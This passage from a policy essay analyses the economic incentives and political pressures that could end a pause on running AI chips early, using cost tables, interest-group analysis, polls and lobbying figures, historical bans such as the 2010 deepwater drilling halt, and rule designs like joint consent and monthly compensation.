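| Idle upkeep saved | None | +$30 million |
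| Return on capital and loss of value | −$917 million | Already sunk |
| Gain from running | About zero | $947 million |

The $917 million figure is based on the assumptions that investors need a 6 percent return and that the chips lose about a fifth of their value each year. Under those assumptions, the campus is barely worth building, but once it is built, its owner gains almost all of its revenue by switching it on. Extra wear on the equipment would reduce that gain by less than $60 million a month.

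The owner of a gas power plant has much less to gain from a restart, because running the plant means buying fuel. If fuel costs $30 for every $40 the plant earns, the owner of an idle plant loses only a quarter of the revenue, compared with 95 percent for the owner of the idle AI campus.

This incentive would weaken over time if other countries kept installing better chips. With slow obsolescence, the monthly gain would fall to about $770 million after one year and $620 million after two. In a worldwide pause with no new chips, it would stay near $947 million. Owners would lose less overall in such a pause, but their incentive to end it would not weaken.

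An owner would gain even more from an exemption than from an end to the pause. If the rental price of an accelerator rose to $18 an hour, the owner of a campus allowed to restart alone could gain about $6.5 billion a month, nearly seven times the gain if everyone restarted. Owners would therefore probably ask for exemptions before asking for an end to the pause, and each exemption granted would make the next one harder to refuse.

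### Who would want the pause to end?

| Group | What an early end would mean | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of idle chips | Gain about $947 million a month per campus | An exemption or an early end |
| Owners of chips still running | Lose up to $5.6 billion a month per campus | A longer pause |
| Lenders | Get regular payments again | An early end, or public support |
| Utilities and power producers | Regain lost sales | An early end, unless minimum charges cover their costs |
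| Other electricity customers | Lose the benefit of lower prices | A longer pause, but few would campaign for it |
| Users of AI services | Regain most of the services they lost | An early end |
| Workers | Builders and technicians regain work, while others may face competition from AI | Divided |
| Countries behind in AI | Lose a chance to catch up | A longer pause |

The owners of permitted chips could become allies of people who fear AI. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", because both groups benefited from bans on Sunday liquor sales. If governments auctioned permits to run chips, they would take most of the owners' profits from the pause and remove much of the owners' reason to support a longer one.

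Some critics expect a pause to protect the leading AI developers too, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in September 2026. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports the worry that a slowdown would strengthen the leaders just as others were trying to catch up. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* compares Sanders's proposal to India's old licensing system, in which big companies hired lawyers and cultivated officials while the rules kept small companies small.

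Some calls to slow down come from the leaders of the AI race. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that in September, when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, Amodei proposed slowing AI development. Karpf supports regulation but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself.

The argument about dominant companies is strongest for a training cap that applies to everyone, because the company with the best model could keep selling it without new competition. If only the leaders had to stop, smaller companies could catch up. A soft pause would hurt developers of every size, although the largest cloud companies would survive it more easily than small neoclouds.

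Users might want to end a pause early for reasons more urgent than money. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, argues that a pause in AI development would let cyberattackers catch up with defenders, because attackers can make up for weaker models with more labor. A soft pause could be worse for defenders than a pause in development, because they would lose much of the AI they already use, while attackers could run downloaded models on hardware outside the pause. A wave of attacks on hospitals or banks could end a pause sooner than a recession would.

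### Polls, ballots and political money

Krueger cites polls from September 2026, before the midterms, in which Americans across the political spectrum already favored a pause on AI development. According to him, most, including 70 percent of Democrats, would even support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acted.

Krueger reports that voters also sided against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures related to data centers. Some Republicans oppose it too. Governor Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire called for a halt to data-center construction and won re-election. Krueger thinks these voters want a pause on AI itself. But people who vote against a new data center may only be objecting to higher electricity bills, and their vote doesn't take away a service they use every day.

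Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, doubts that support for a pause will last. He opposes a pause even if only catastrophic risks matter, because he thinks the most likely versions would set safety back. Barnett expects support to become harder to win as people and armies come to depend on AI, though he says job losses or misuse could increase it.

The industry has plenty of money to influence that debate. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025, according to press reports. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their own models for persuasion. He cites a case where an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics.

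These sums are small next to what owners could lose in a pause. Leading the Future's $125 million is about what one reference campus would lose in four idle days. Ending a pause a year early would save the owners of 36 campuses about $409 billion, so raising the chance of that by one percentage point would be worth about $4 billion to them. The November results suggest that spending can't win every vote, but during a pause the owners would need to persuade only the officials who could end it.

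In the United States, the officials who could end a pause would depend on how it began. Londoño (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that strict AI laws would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. If a pause became law, a president who supported it could veto a repeal, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override the veto. A president who had ordered a pause without Congress could end it in a day.

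### How three temporary bans ended

| Ban | Planned end | Actual end |
|---|---|---|
| Deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, from May 2010 | 30 November 2010 | 12 October 2010, but new permits took until February 2011 |
| US funding for some virus research, from October 2014 | When a new policy was ready | 19 December 2017 |
| Two Anthropic models, from 12 June 2026 | No fixed date | 30 June 2026, with access restored the next day |

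After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to drilling at 33 deepwater wells. Companies that served the rigs sued, and in June a federal judge blocked the ban because the government hadn't justified stopping every rig. The government issued a new ban in July. Engineers permanently sealed the leaking well in September. The government then ended the second ban seven weeks early, saying that new safety rules had reduced the risk.

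Cost may have contributed to the ban's early end. The government estimated that the ban would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana blocked the president's choice of budget director in protest, and kept doing so for weeks after the ban ended because companies still weren't getting permits. Although the ban officially ended early, the first permit for the kind of well it covered came on 28 February 2011, three months after the original end date.

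The research ban stopped new federal money for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It affected 21 projects, ten of which officials later exempted. The ban was to end only when the government adopted a new policy, which took 38 months. The government then lifted it, with a system in place for reviewing risky proposals before funding them. The ban cost too little to create much pressure to end it sooner.

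The ban on Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was an export control that barred access by all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic cut off all users because the order took effect at once and the company couldn't check their nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

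The government allowed some of its own organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had added safeguards against a cybersecurity risk that Amazon researchers had found, and had agreed to work with the government on security assessments. The company was surely losing business, but nothing published shows that this persuaded the government. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

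In all three cases, the government could point to new rules or safeguards when it lifted the ban. This suggests a ban is easier to end when officials know what they are waiting for. Anthropic had a particular flaw to fix, but there is no agreed list of what would make superintelligence safe. An AI pause that waited for such a list could, like the research ban, last much longer than planned.

No government had to maintain any of these bans despite losses as large as those from a soft pause. Deepwater rigs rented for around $500,000 a day in 2010, so 33 of them earned about $500 million a month, roughly half of what a single reference campus would lose in a month.

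### Rules that would make an early end harder

A legislature can usually repeal its own laws, so no rule can completely bind a later government. Kydland and Prescott recommend rules over case-by-case decisions. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can prescribe one response for all circumstances or different responses for different ones, as long as the policymaker sets them in advance. A pause law could fix an end date, or list the safety tests that would allow an earlier restart.

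Requiring several governments to approve an early restart is probably the best protection, because a lobby would have to persuade all of them. Buterin's proposal would enforce this in the chips, which would need weekly signatures to run. But the requirement could also keep the chips off after the pause should have ended. Suppose each of three bodies had a 20 percent chance of favoring a restart in any given month, independently of the others. One body deciding alone would take five months on average to approve a restart, while it would take 125 months on average for all three to favor one in the same month.

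It would be safer to require everyone's consent for a restart only until the planned end date, after which the chips would restart unless the governments agreed to extend the pause. The three bodies could even sign and publish the permissions for the weeks after that date at the start of the pause. Chips with reliable clocks would then restart on schedule even if one body refused to cooperate, though the bodies would lose the power to extend the pause.

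A review date achieves little unless the rules specify what happens if the parties don't agree. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a pause in commercial whaling and promised a review by 1990. The pause is still in force, and lifting it takes a three-quarters majority. By contrast, the American ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew it.

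**Physical removal.** Moving the chips to storage would delay the benefits of an early restart by about 14 weeks, or a few weeks if a government sent enough workers. A politician who wanted good economic news before an election might find that too slow, and other countries would have time to object. But removal would be an expensive way to create a modest obstacle, because the owner would face the same delay after a pause that ended on time, and 14 more weeks without revenue would cost the reference campus about $3 billion.

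**Monthly compensation.** Paying the reference campus $234 million a month for upkeep and interest would lower its gain from restarting to $713 million, if the payments stopped when the pause did. The owner would still have a strong incentive to restart, but the payments would prevent many of the defaults that could end a pause in its first year. A lump sum at the start would give owners no reason to support the rest of the pause. Monthly payments would also need secure funding. They would total $8.4 billion a month for 36 campuses, and a legislature that had to approve each payment could end the pause by refusing one.

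Mutual inspections would ease the fear that a rival has secretly restarted. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 without agreeing on inspections. The Soviet Union prepared in secret and resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Barnett points to the later START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He doubts that today's leaders would accept the same for AI unless they thought it necessary to avoid a catastrophe. Even perfect inspections wouldn't stop two governments in recession from agreeing to end the pause.

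These measures work best together. Joint consent and inspections would make it harder for one government to leave early, and monthly payments would reduce the pressure on all of them to do so. An automatic end date would reassure owners and lenders that the pause was temporary.

### When a temporary pause doesn't end

Critics also worry that a brief pause could become a permanent ban. A smaller pause has outlasted its planned length before. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and it lasted a year.

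Some supporters of a pause would welcome a longer one, and Krueger wants a moratorium with no end date. Others say a global pause would end when governments agreed that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. But agreement could take decades, because each government would define safety for itself and officials might be as wary of approving a restart as Japan's were.

The opposition could also weaken with time. After two years, some owners would be bankrupt, their engineers would have other jobs, and companies would have learned to work with less AI. A pause might therefore become easier to extend after its first year, even if the original reason for it no longer applied.

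A permanent pause would do much more harm than a delayed restart. Londoño cites a Stanford University team that used AI to help design viruses, which killed bacteria that had become resistant to a natural virus. A two-year pause might delay treatments based on such work, but a permanent one could prevent some of them. Repeated extensions would also strengthen the owners' legal claims to compensation, which in the United States could reach $35 billion for the chips at each reference campus.
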